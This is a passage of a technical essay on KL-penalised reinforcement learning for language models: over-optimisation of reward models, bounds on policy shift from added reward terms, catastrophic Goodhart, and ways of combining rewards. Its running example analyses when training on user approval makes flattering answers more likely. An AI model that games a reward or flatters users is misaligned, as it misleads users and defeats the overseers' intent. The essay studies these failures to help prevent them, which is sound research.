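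According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, a small β can cause collapse when the network can't represent the ideal policy, which is the reference policy with all wrong answers removed. At a small β, wrong answers lower the objective far more than lost variety does, so the best policy the network can represent may be one that repeats a few safe answers. This is a qualitative prediction, not a measurement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. But shifting probability between equally rewarded answers doesn't change the average reward, so any pressure to drop one of them must come from how training maximises it.

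GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the reward. They pick a threshold for good responses and an anchor z, the good response that the reference finds most likely. Every good response y then receives the reward

R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

The extra term cancels the reference probability, so all the good responses become equally likely at the optimum. In the task with two numbers, many of the corrected runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In a chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the corrected model scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, while a model trained with the same algorithm but no correction scored 1.28, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct answers rose from 3.9 to 4.1, which is within the margin of error.

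The correction also stops the reference policy from holding down the probability of rare responses. With approval as the only reward, a threshold of 0.7 and β = 0.5, it would raise the probability of the flattering response from 26% to 43%. The correction is therefore only as safe as the score used to decide which responses are good.

### Over-optimisation

A lower β amplifies errors in the reward as well as its useful information. Suppose the developer in the feedback example cares only about quality but trains on quality plus 0.6 times approval. The total rewards are 1.00 for the candid response, 1.02 for the mixed one and 0.60 for the flattering one. As β falls, the policy first moves away from the flattering response, and average quality rises from 0.74 in the reference to 0.80 at β = 0.15. Below that, the policy shifts toward the mixed response because of its mistaken advantage of 0.02.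 Average quality falls to 0.73 at β = 0.02 and approaches 0.60 as β approaches zero.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then declined. For reinforcement learning, they described the gold reward by

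gain = d(A − B log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and A and B are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1).

In their experiments, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward there. The penalty could still stop the policy before the gold reward declined, but so could ending training early. This result comes from a single training set-up with one kind of reward model.

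*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation.

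Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available and a fraction ρ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, then a policy with divergence K can gain at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2ρM)})

The first part of the minimum is the earlier bound. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even a perfect choice among the relevant responses in the data can't be better than the best of about 2ρM random draws. The theory suggests letting the divergence grow roughly with log(ρM), so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

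The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The fits in √log M and log M were statistically indistinguishable for that proxy, but √log M fitted significantly better than log M for the larger ones. Adding noise that changed about a third of the preference labels made the fits slightly worse.

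These experiments come close to testing the closed form directly, because in one version Aouad and colleagues tilted each pool of responses by the exponentiated proxy reward instead of training a policy. The results matched those from picking the highest-scoring of N responses. But reweighting samples leaves out the errors of real training, and with 8,192 samples it can't produce a divergence above log 8,192, about 9. The gold rewards again came from a model rather than people. In four prompts they checked, these rewards were skewed towards low scores, so the good fit doesn't depend on the theory's assumption of normality holding exactly.

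### Training without a penalty

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the responses with the highest total reward. At β = 0, the objective no longer includes the reference, so any division of probability among those responses is optimal.

This matters less when a program simply checks whether an answer is correct. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and the reference is right 25% of the time. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference then stays below log 4, about 1.39, however small β becomes. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, adds that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and gives this as a reason the penalty now plays a smaller role.

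An auxiliary term removes some of that safety by breaking ties between correct answers. If the developer adds a style term with a weight of 0.001, the optimal policy without a KL penalty gives only the correct answers with the best style. Further changes to a weight have no effect until they change which response has the highest total reward.

Real training stops before reaching that point, and an idealised version shows how stopping can replace β. Suppose each update maximises expected reward minus 1/s times the KL divergence from the current policy, where s is the step size. Each update then tilts the policy by s·R, and after n updates the policy is

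π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(n s R(x,y))

This is the optimal policy for β = 1/(ns). With a step size of 0.02, a hundred updates correspond to β = 0.5 and two hundred to β = 0.25. PPO and GRPO only approximate such updates, since they learn from a limited sample and change parameters that all prompts share. Their clipping restrains each update, but the next update starts from the new policy, so clipping slows the change without limiting its total size.

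On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own responses, may also favour solutions close to the starting point. In experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), described in Lambert's chapter *Regularization*, models trained with reinforcement learning diverged less from the base model than supervised models that performed equally well on a new task. Divergence on the new task's prompts also predicted how much the model forgot of older tasks (R² = 0.96). This tendency is helpful, but it does not limit how far the policy can diverge.

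Few studies have directly compared training with and without the penalty. In Singhal and colleagues' 2023 length-only experiments, removing it eliminated almost all of the improvement on conversations but hardly affected results on technical questions. Lambert reports a newer comparison from TMax (2026), a training recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0. The lower reward is expected, since the penalty gives up some reward to keep the policy near the reference. The choice of β = 0 therefore shows that the developers valued the extra reward more than staying near the reference.

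Other developers have also dropped the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 recipe omits it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He also shows a run at β = 0 that trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on verifiable rewards for about a million episodes. The reward climbed, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably.

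In long tasks with many tool calls, the policy being trained can drift away from the slightly older copy that wrote the responses, which makes training unstable. In TMax, instabilities grew more common beyond 10 turns and didn't occur below 5. Newer recipes therefore ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. This keeps individual updates reliable, but it doesn't hold the policy near the original model, because the older copy is also updated during training. A new reward term can then keep pulling on the policy for as long as training lasts.

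## The largest shift a bounded reward term can cause

If β is positive and an auxiliary term has a limited range, there is a ceiling on how far the term can move the optimal policy, and a developer can calculate it before training. It depends only on the nominal weight w, the range Δ and β, which combine into

L = wΔ/β

Let π₀ be the optimal policy without the term and π₁ the optimal policy with it. The policy π₀ may already reflect other rewards. The policy π₁ is π₀ tilted by g(y) = (w/β) r(x,y), and L is the width of the interval that contains every value of g. If the weight is negative, the same results hold with |w| in place of w.

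### The bound on odds

Let S be any set of responses, such as all those that flatter the user. Its odds are its probability divided by the probability of all other responses. The normaliser cancels in this ratio, so

odds₁(S) = Σ_{y in S} π₀(y) e^(g(y)) / Σ_{y not in S} π₀(y) e^(g(y))

The numerator is at most e^(g_max) π₀(S), and the denominator is at least e^(g_min) (1 − π₀(S)). Since g_max − g_min = L, the odds can grow by a factor of at most e^L. Exchanging the highest and lowest values gives the lower limit:

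e^(−L) odds₀(S) ≤ odds₁(S) ≤ e^L odds₀(S)

A term reaches the upper limit only if it gives its highest score to every response in S and its lowest score to all the others. A format check that gives 1 to a bulleted list and 0 to anything else does this, so it multiplies the odds of a bulleted list by e^L.

In the feedback example, approval has a range of 1, so an approval weight of 1 gives L = 2. Under the policy trained on quality alone, the flattering response has a probability of 0.020. Multiplying its odds by e² = 7.4 gives a ceiling of 0.128. Training with approval raises its probability only to 0.075, because the mixed response scores 0.7 on approval and takes much of the gain in probability. A term that gave 1 to flattery and 0 to the other two responses would raise it to 0.128.

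The ceiling also applies to the overall rate of a behaviour across many prompts, as long as L is the largest value on any of them. On one prompt, a probability p can rise to at most

h(p) = p e^L / (1 − p + p e^L)

The function h is concave, so the average of h(p) over the prompts is never more than h of the average p, and the bound also holds for the average rate. Suppose a term with L = 1 appears to raise a behaviour from 2% to 20%. The odds have grown by a factor of about 12, but the term can account for a factor of at most 2.7. Either something else changed too, or training did not reach the optimum.

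### The bounds on divergence and total variation

To bound the KL divergence, let π_t be π₀ tilted by t·g, and let t run from 0 to 1. The divergence of π_t from π₀ grows at the rate t Var_t(g), as it did earlier when 1/β increased, so

KL(π₁‖π₀) = ∫₀¹ t Var_t(g) dt

A variance is never larger than the average squared distance from any fixed point. Every value of g lies within L/2 of the middle of its interval, so the variance is at most L²/4. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the divergence is at most L²/8. The divergence in the other direction has 1 − t in place of t and has the same upper bound. In the example, the bound is 0.5, and the actual values are 0.27 for KL(π₁‖π₀) and 0.25 for KL(π₀‖π₁).

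The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. If a set has log-odds u under π₀, its log-odds under π₁ are at most u + L, so its probability rises by at most σ(u + L) − σ(u), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. This difference is largest at u = −L/2, where it equals

σ(L/2) − σ(−L/2) = tanh(L/4)

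The same limit applies to the change in the average of any trait measured from 0 to 1. For L = 2, the limit is 0.46. The approval term moves 0.34 of the probability, all of it away from the candid response, and lowers average quality by 0.17.

| L | Largest factor on the odds | A 1% behaviour can reach | A 10% behaviour can reach | Largest KL divergence | Largest total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
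| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 15% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 86% | 2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.7% | 8 | 0.96 |

Above L = 8, the divergence limit of Phan and colleagues, which is simply L here, is lower than L²/8.

The KL bound also limits how much retraining can improve the new objective. If the developer adds the term but keeps the old policy, the objective falls short of its maximum by β KL(π₀‖π₁), which is at most w²Δ²/(8β). In the example, the shortfall is 0.12 and the limit is 0.25. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves a similar bound for multi-step tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. In these tasks, the reference policy falls short of the optimum by at most H³/(8β), where H is the effective number of steps. The bound is cubic in H because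 the reward still to come can vary by up to H at each step, which contributes up to H²/(8β), and there are about H steps.

A bound based on a term's variance can be tighter than one based on its range. One of Liu's lemmas implies that for L ≤ 1, KL(π₁‖π₀) is at most 0.72 times the variance of g under π₁. At an approval weight of 0.5, the variance bound is 0.096, the range bound is 0.125, and the actual divergence is 0.063. The two bounds differ much more for a term that gives almost every response the same score.

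### Replacing one term with another

If the developer replaces a term with another of the same range and weight, the exponent can change by up to 2L, because the new score can be at its maximum where the old one was at its minimum, and vice versa. The limits become e^(2L) for the odds, L²/2 for the divergence and tanh(L/2) for total variation. In the feedback example, replacing quality with approval reduces the odds of candour over flattery by the maximum factor, e⁴, from 37:1 to about 0.7:1.

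The probability of a single response can't grow by more than a factor of e^(2L) either, which matters for reusing old data. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) study a learner that repeatedly estimates a reward between 0 and 1 and samples from the policy that is optimal for its estimate. Any two such policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β) on every response, so responses drawn from earlier policies remain informative about later ones. This lets the learner do without a bonus for trying uncertain responses when β is large. In a simulation with three prompts and three responses, at large and moderate β the learner did better than one with a bonus, but at small β it did worse.

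In *Online Markov decision processes with policy iteration*, Ma, Zhang and Sugiyama (2015) used an earlier bound, related to the total-variation bound, for rewards that change over time. They show that the absolute changes in the probabilities sum to at most a constant times the largest change in any reward. By the bound above, 1/β is a large enough constant. If no reward changes by more than 0.1 and β = 0.5, the absolute changes sum to at most 0.2, so at most 10% of the probability moves.

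### Choosing a weight from a tolerated shift

A developer can also work backwards from the shift that is acceptable. To keep a behaviour with a current rate of p at or below q, it is enough to choose

w ≤ (β/Δ) log [q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

Suppose the developer in the feedback example will accept flattery on up to 5% of answers. The formula gives an approval weight of 0.49, at which the true probability of flattery is 4.0%. The probability reaches 5% at a weight of about 0.65, so the formula's weight is roughly a quarter lower than necessary. However, it guarantees that flattery stays within the limit without the developer having to know the approval scores of the other responses.

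A limit on one behaviour leaves the others free to move. At a weight of 0.49, the candid response falls from 72% to 56%. A developer who wants no set of responses to gain or lose more than τ in probability can instead choose

w ≤ (2β/Δ) log [(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)]

For τ = 0.1 this gives a weight of 0.20, and the actual shift is 0.06. To keep the divergence at or below κ, the condition is w ≤ (β/Δ)√(8κ). If the developer adds several terms, their values of L add up in the worst case, so the limit on L applies to their sum.

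These weights become tiny at the small values of β that many recent recipes use. At β = 0.001, as in DeepSeek-R1's main run, a term with a range of 1 and a weight of 0.0007 can raise the probability of a behaviour from 1% to 2%. At a weight of 1, L is 1,000, so the guarantee is useless.

### The same inequality in differential privacy

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, introduced a method in 2007 that rests on the same inequality. Their exponential mechanism chooses an output on the basis of private records while limiting what the choice reveals about any one record. As Ligett (2016) sets out in *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*, it picks output t for data set x with a probability proportional to

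exp(ε u(x,t) / (2Δu))

where u is a score and Δu, the sensitivity, is the most that adding or removing one record can change any score. Adding a record can therefore raise or lower the exponent of each output by at most ε/2. The changes lie in an interval of width ε, so L = ε, and the probability of any set of outputs grows by a factor of at most e^ε. This is the definition of ε-differential privacy. The 2 in the denominator has the same origin as the 2L for a replaced term, since one output's score may rise while another's falls.

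The KL bound has a counterpart in differential privacy. According to *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, a mechanism whose log-probability ratios stay in an interval of width η satisfies concentrated differential privacy with parameter η²/8. This condition limits the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. The general conversion from ε-differential privacy gives a weaker parameter of ε²/2, which is four times as large. Jinshuo (2020) therefore advises analysing the exponential mechanism by its range rather than its sensitivity, and calculates that this allows 16 times as many queries at the same final level of privacy. The distinction also matters for rewards, because adding a constant to every score is a change with a range of zero.

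McSherry and Talwar point out that people have little reason to lie to such a mechanism, because no one person can change the outcome much. We can't assume the same of ordinary RLHF. Privacy engineers choose ε to make the guarantee strong, but developers choose β for other reasons, and one person's ratings might change a learned reward by far more than β.

### Robustness to errors in the reward

The KL penalty also gives a guarantee about rewards other than the one used in training. Let v be the true reward and r the reward in training. No policy can raise E[f] − KL above log E_ref[exp(f)], as in the earlier proof of the sub-Gaussian bound. Setting f = (r − v)/β and rearranging gives, for every policy π,

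E_π[v] ≥ J(π) − β log E_ref[exp((r − v)/β)]

where J(π) is the training objective. The right-hand side is a floor under the true reward. For any v whose last term is zero or negative, the true reward is at least J(π), so the policy that maximises J has the best guarantee against this whole set of alternative rewards. For each policy there is one v in the set for which the floor is exact, namely r − β log(π/π_ref).

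*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves this for many kinds of regulariser and for multi-step tasks. It treats the regularised objective as a game in which an adversary picks the worst reward but is penalised for departing from the original one. For entropy and KL regularisation, this penalty grows exponentially with the amount by which the original reward exceeds the adversary's. The paper also proves that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. For a single prompt this is a weak result, because the worst-case reward at the optimum is the same for every response (0.82 in the quality example), and every policy is optimal for a constant reward.

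The faulty quality score from earlier gave the flattering response 2 instead of 0. The policy trained on that score has an objective of 1.17. Subtracting the 0.92 correction for the error shows that true quality must average at least 0.25 under this policy. The actual average is 0.43, about half of what training on the correct score achieves.

The protection is strongest against errors on rare responses, provided the errors are not too large. Suppose β = 0.05 and the reward overrates a one-in-a-million response. An error of 0.7 lowers the floor by only 0.04, but an error of 1.4 lowers it by 0.71. The floor starts to fall quickly when the error reaches about β log(1/p), the reward advantage that makes a response of reference probability p common. As β approaches zero, the drop in the floor approaches the largest overrating of any response the reference can produce, however rare.

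### Terms without a useful limit

All the bounds on π₁ are useful only when Δ is finite and reasonably small, which isn't true for some common terms. If answers can run to 4,000 tokens, even a bonus of 0.001 per token gives wΔ = 4, so L = 80 at β = 0.05. Log-probability terms are worse, because a single very unlikely token can make the term arbitrarily negative. Normalising a term can also enlarge its range.

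The usual remedy is to clip the term to a fixed interval, as Li and colleagues do with their marked scores. The clipped term no longer distinguishes between responses beyond the limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped profits, whose reward would not reflect the full size of huge gains or losses. This matters less for a style or length bonus, where extreme scores rarely mean much.

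A penalty without a lower limit is less of a problem than a bonus without an upper one. The average of e^g is at least e to the power of the average of g, so

π₁(S) ≤ π₀(S) exp[(w/β)(r_max − E₀[r])]

where E₀[r] is the term's average under the old policy. If a penalty is zero for nearly all responses and enormous for a few, r_max − E₀[r] can still be small, and no behaviour can become much more common. This version can also be tighter for bounded terms. In the feedback example it limits flattery to 0.096, rather than 0.128, but the developer has to know the average approval of the old policy.

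### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward has a heavy tail if the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any positive KL divergence, some policy reaches that average within that divergence. The policy assigns a total probability of c/t to responses with rewards above t. These responses add at least about c to the average, while the divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is their total probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

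Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. A sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 1 could gain at most 0.024 for the same divergence. The closed form does not apply to the heavy-tailed reward, because Z(x) is infinite at every β and the objective has no maximum. If the tail comes from errors in the reward, nearly all of the 15-point gain is error and true utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

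Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without bound as β falls. In the product form, the factors for error and utility separate, so the policy's distribution of utility is the same as if the reward contained no error. This argument needs tails thinner than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution are. With an exponential tail of scale s, Z(x) becomes infinite once β falls to s.

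Independence between the reward's errors and utility is a strong assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed, and the reward has errors only when utility lies between −1 and 1. They state that average utility tends to 0 as selection for reward becomes stricter. A direct calculation gives 1 instead, both for strict selection and for small β, but their point still holds because utility stops improving. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

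Tests on real reward models gave little sign of heavy tails. When the Starling 7B reward model scored 16,000 texts by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would let a policy gain much reward with little divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and add about 0.02 to the average reward. The evidence covers two older reward models, and the search could try only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

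A model with a maximum answer length can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a finite range and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The bound with L still holds, but one extreme score is enough to make L very large. A bounded auxiliary term can't cause this failure, but it doesn't prevent it if the primary reward has heavy-tailed errors.

### No penalty, and prompts that share a network

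At β = 0, L is infinite for any positive weight, so there is no ceiling on how far the term can shift the odds. In the idealised case of n updates with step size s, stopping early sets a ceiling, with L = nswΔ. This ceiling rises with every update, as it does each time the reference policy is replaced.

The bounds also depend on the assumption that each prompt is a separate optimisation problem. In a trained network, a reward term can change the answers even to prompts where its L is zero, much as the habits that Li and colleagues rewarded spread to new test problems.

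A weaker guarantee covers any network and any β, including zero. Let J₀ be the old objective averaged over the training prompts, and let π₀ and π₁ now be the best policies the network can reach without and with the new term. Because π₁ does at least as well as π₀ on the new objective,

J₀(π₀) − J₀(π₁) ≤ w (E₁[r] − E₀[r]) ≤ wΔ

Adding a term with weight w and range Δ can therefore lower the old objective by at most wΔ. With a weight of 0.01 and a range of 1, the drop is at most 0.01, even if the term completely changes a trait that the old objective did not score.

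## Minimums, thresholds and gates instead of weighted sums

In a weighted sum, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. If quality and approval both have a weight of 1, a response can lose 0.5 in quality, gain 0.5 in approval and keep the same total. A developer who wants to prevent such trades can combine the terms with another function,

R(x,y) = g(r_1(x,y), ..., r_k(x,y))

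which might take the lowest score, multiply the scores, or count one score only when another is high enough.

The earlier derivation works for any reward function, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the result in this general form. Here the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(g(r_1, ..., r_k)/β) / Z(x)

and the reward shifts the log-odds between two responses by the difference in g divided by β.

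However, exp(g/β) doesn't split into one factor per term, so the terms no longer have fixed effective weights. The closest equivalent to the nominal weight w_i is the slope ∂g/∂r_i, the local weight of term i. It equals w_i for every response in a weighted sum, but under other rules it depends on the response's other scores, so a term can matter a lot for one response and not at all for another.

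The zero point of each term also matters when the reward is a minimum. Subtracting 1 from every quality score doesn't change the optimal policy for a weighted sum. But if the reward is the lower of quality and approval, the subtraction makes quality lower than or equal to approval for all three responses in the feedback example. Approval then has no effect, and the optimal policy is the same as for quality alone. Human comparisons don't determine the zero point, so a developer has to choose one before taking the minimum of two learned rewards.

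### Five rules in the feedback example

The table applies five rules to quality and approval at β = 0.5. The gate gives a response its approval score if its quality exceeds 0.5, and −1 otherwise. The soft minimum is a smooth version of the minimum.

| Rule | Rewards (candid, mixed, flattering) | Candid | Mixed | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.50, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
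| Soft minimum (α = −5) | 0.14, 0.64, 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Minimum | 0, 0.60, 0 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0, 0.42, 0 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Gate | 0, 0.70, −1 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

All five rules make the mixed response the most likely, since it is the only one with a reasonable score on both terms. Only the gate changes the odds between candour and flattery. The other four rules are symmetric in quality and approval, so a response with scores of 1 and 0 gets the same reward as one with 0 and 1, and the odds stay at the reference policy's 5 to 1.

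A sum with weights of 2 and 2 gives exactly the same policy here as the minimum. Both rules put the mixed response 0.6 ahead of the other two, and only these differences affect the policy.

If the mixed response scores only 0.3 on approval, no pair of positive weights makes it the best choice, as we saw earlier. Under the minimum, it still has the highest reward. Its probability is 0.55 at β = 0.5 and approaches 1 as β falls. A weighted sum could reproduce the policy at β = 0.5 only with weights of −3 on quality and approval, which would penalise both.

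A minimum is an improvement if the developer needs every response to be acceptable on every term, but a sum is better for getting good averages. The blend of candour and flattery in the earlier example has a higher average on both terms than a policy that always gives this mixed response, but each of its responses fails completely on one of them.

### Minimum and soft minimum

Under a minimum, the lowest term has a local weight of 1 and the others have 0. Raising quality from 0.2 to 0.9 earns nothing if approval is 0.1. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a smoother family of rules for combining the rewards of different people:

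g_α = (1/α) log [(1/k) Σ_i exp(α r_i)]

At α = 0 they define it as the plain average. It approaches the minimum as α goes to −∞ and the maximum as α goes to +∞. Differentiating gives the local weight of term i:

exp(α r_i) / Σ_j exp(α r_j)

These weights always sum to one, and for negative α the lowest score has the largest weight. At α = −5, the weights for the mixed response are 0.62 on quality and 0.38 on approval. For the candid response, which has no approval, they are 0.007 and 0.993. A gain in the higher score can still offset a loss in the lower one, but the gain required grows exponentially with the gap between them.

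Putting g_α into the closed form gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [(1/k) Σ_i exp(α r_i(x,y))]^(1/(αβ))

At α = 1/β the outer exponent is 1, so the optimum is a mixture of the single-reward experts, each weighted by its own normaliser. This policy can produce a response that is likely under only one expert. At α = 0 the optimum is the geometric mean of the experts, as it is for any equally weighted average of the rewards. At α = −1/β it is a harmonic mean, again scaled by the normalisers, which puts little probability on a response unless it is reasonably likely under every expert.

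Park and colleagues also give a version without the logarithm, the average of (exp(α r_i) − 1)/α, and remark that both versions have the same optimal policy because the logarithm is an increasing function. This is true for a single prompt without a KL penalty, when the best policy picks the top response. With a penalty, the optimal policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between the responses' scores, which the logarithm changes. At α = −5 and β = 0.5, the version without the logarithm gives the three responses probabilities of 0.46, 0.45 and 0.09, whereas the soft minimum gives 0.29, 0.65 and 0.06.

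Taking the minimum limits the damage from a term that is too high but not from one that is too low. The faulty quality score from earlier gives the flattering response 2 instead of 0. With the equal average, this error raises flattery from 9% to 42%. With the minimum, it raises flattery from 5% to 29%, because the reward can't exceed the approval score of 1. But if a term is wrongly low for a good response, it sets that response's reward, however high the other scores are.

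Park and colleagues describe how one labeller could exploit a rule that takes the minimum. Suppose many labellers each divide 100% between two answers. One labeller truly favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. Taking the lowest figure for each answer and renormalising gives the first answer one third. If the lone labeller exaggerates and reports about 87 to 13, the result becomes 60 to 40, which is what that labeller wanted. This works however many other labellers there are, whereas one person's influence on an average shrinks as the group grows.

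### Products, thresholds, vetoes and gates

When the reward is the product of two scores, the local weight of each score is the other score. If safety is 0, extra helpfulness adds nothing to the reward, and if safety is 0.5, it adds half as much as it would in a fully safe response. The scores must not be negative, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

A threshold adds a fixed reward w if a score exceeds τ and nothing otherwise. The local weight is zero everywhere except at the jump. Like the format check in the previous section, the threshold multiplies the odds of passing by e^(w/β). Responses that pass keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, so the probability of a barely adequate response is scaled by the same factor as that of an excellent one.

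A veto subtracts a penalty M from the reward of every response that breaks a rule, which multiplies the odds of a violation by e^(−M/β). This factor is positive for any finite M, so a finite veto never reduces the probability of a violation to zero. If the developer rewards quality and approval with weights of 1 each, the flattering response has a probability of 8%. A veto of 1 on flattery lowers this to 1.1%, and getting it below one in a million takes a veto of about 5.7.

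The veto also has to outweigh everything else in the reward. If the rest of the reward has a range of Δ, then

odds of a violation ≤ reference odds × exp(−(M − Δ)/β)

When M is greater than Δ, every response that follows the rule scores higher than every response that breaks it, so lowering β drives the probability of a violation towards zero. When M is smaller, a violation may still earn the highest total, in which case lowering β makes that violation more common. An infinite veto removes all violations from the reference policy and tilts what remains, so it requires a reference that sometimes follows the rule.

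Some developers score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points, and set the whole score to zero if one criterion fails. This multiplies the score by 0 or 1 instead of subtracting a fixed penalty M. The violating response loses only the points it had, so it ties with a harmless response that earned none. It trails a compliant response with score h by only h, which may be very little on prompts where following the rule makes a good answer difficult. Subtracting M as well would widen the gap to h + M.

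A gate switches between two scores. In an early example, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) on the safety score for prompts it had marked as risky and for responses whose safety score fell below a threshold, and on the helpfulness score for everything else. Helpfulness therefore can't compensate for poor safety, but on an ordinary prompt, increasing safety further above the threshold doesn't raise the reward.

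The reward given to responses that fail the gate matters as much as the threshold. If the gate in the feedback example gave 0 instead of −1 for low quality, flattery would get the same reward as candour, and its probability would rise from 0.6% to 4.5%. Unlike the constraints discussed earlier, which limit an average over all responses, a gate applies its limit to each response.

### The lowest score and the lowest average

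A developer can take the minimum before averaging over responses or after it. The minimum in the table comes first: each response earns its own lowest score. The alternative is to average each term over the policy's responses and then maximise the lowest of these averages:

max over π of [min_i E[r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref)]

This second objective leads back to a weighted sum. The lowest of k averages is also the lowest weighted average of them, because putting all the weight on the smallest does best. The objective can therefore be written with a minimum over weights λ that are non-negative and sum to one:

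max over π, min over λ, of [E[Σ_i λ_i r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref)]

The expression is linear in λ and concave in π, so by Sion's minimax theorem the maximum and minimum can be swapped. For any fixed λ, the best policy is the ordinary optimum for the weighted sum, with a value of β log Z. The remaining step is to find the weights λ* that minimise the average of log Z over prompts. *MPO* (Wang, Gui et al., 2025) gives this argument for language models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly describes maximising the worst case as taking the lowest value over all linear weightings, and warns that this may not reach every Pareto-optimal policy.

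In the feedback example, the weights are 0.16 for quality and 0.84 for approval. The optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.25, 0.56 and 0.19, and average quality and average approval both equal 0.58. Flattery is nearly four times as likely as under the per-response minimum. Flattering responses raise average approval while candid ones raise average quality, so bad responses of opposite kinds can still offset each other.

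Wang, Gui and colleagues first subtract β log Z_i from each term. This is the highest value of reward minus penalty that training on that term alone could achieve. Without the subtraction, a term that is always lower than the rest would determine the policy. After the subtraction, by the identity from the first derivation, the objective for term i equals −β KL(π‖π_i), where π_i is the expert for that term. Maximising the smallest of these values minimises the policy's largest divergence from any expert. In the example, the subtraction changes the approval weight from 0.84 to 0.51 and lowers flattery from 19% to 9%. It has more effect here than the choice to maximise the smallest term.

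In practice, the method trains one expert per reward, samples responses from the reference and adjusts the weights iteratively, without further reinforcement learning. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) instead solves for the worst-case weights at each decoding step, so the weights can change partway through an answer.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the lowest average reward of any user group, to protect minority groups. It learns a separate reward model for each group. Each training step updates the policy with PPO on the reward of the group whose average is currently lowest. If training converges, the share of steps spent on each group acts as its weight.

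They tested this on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. Each comparison model used a single reward model trained on both groups' data, in proportions that varied between models. The table gives win rates (%) against the base model for groups A and B, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pair of groups | Lowest average | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
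|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

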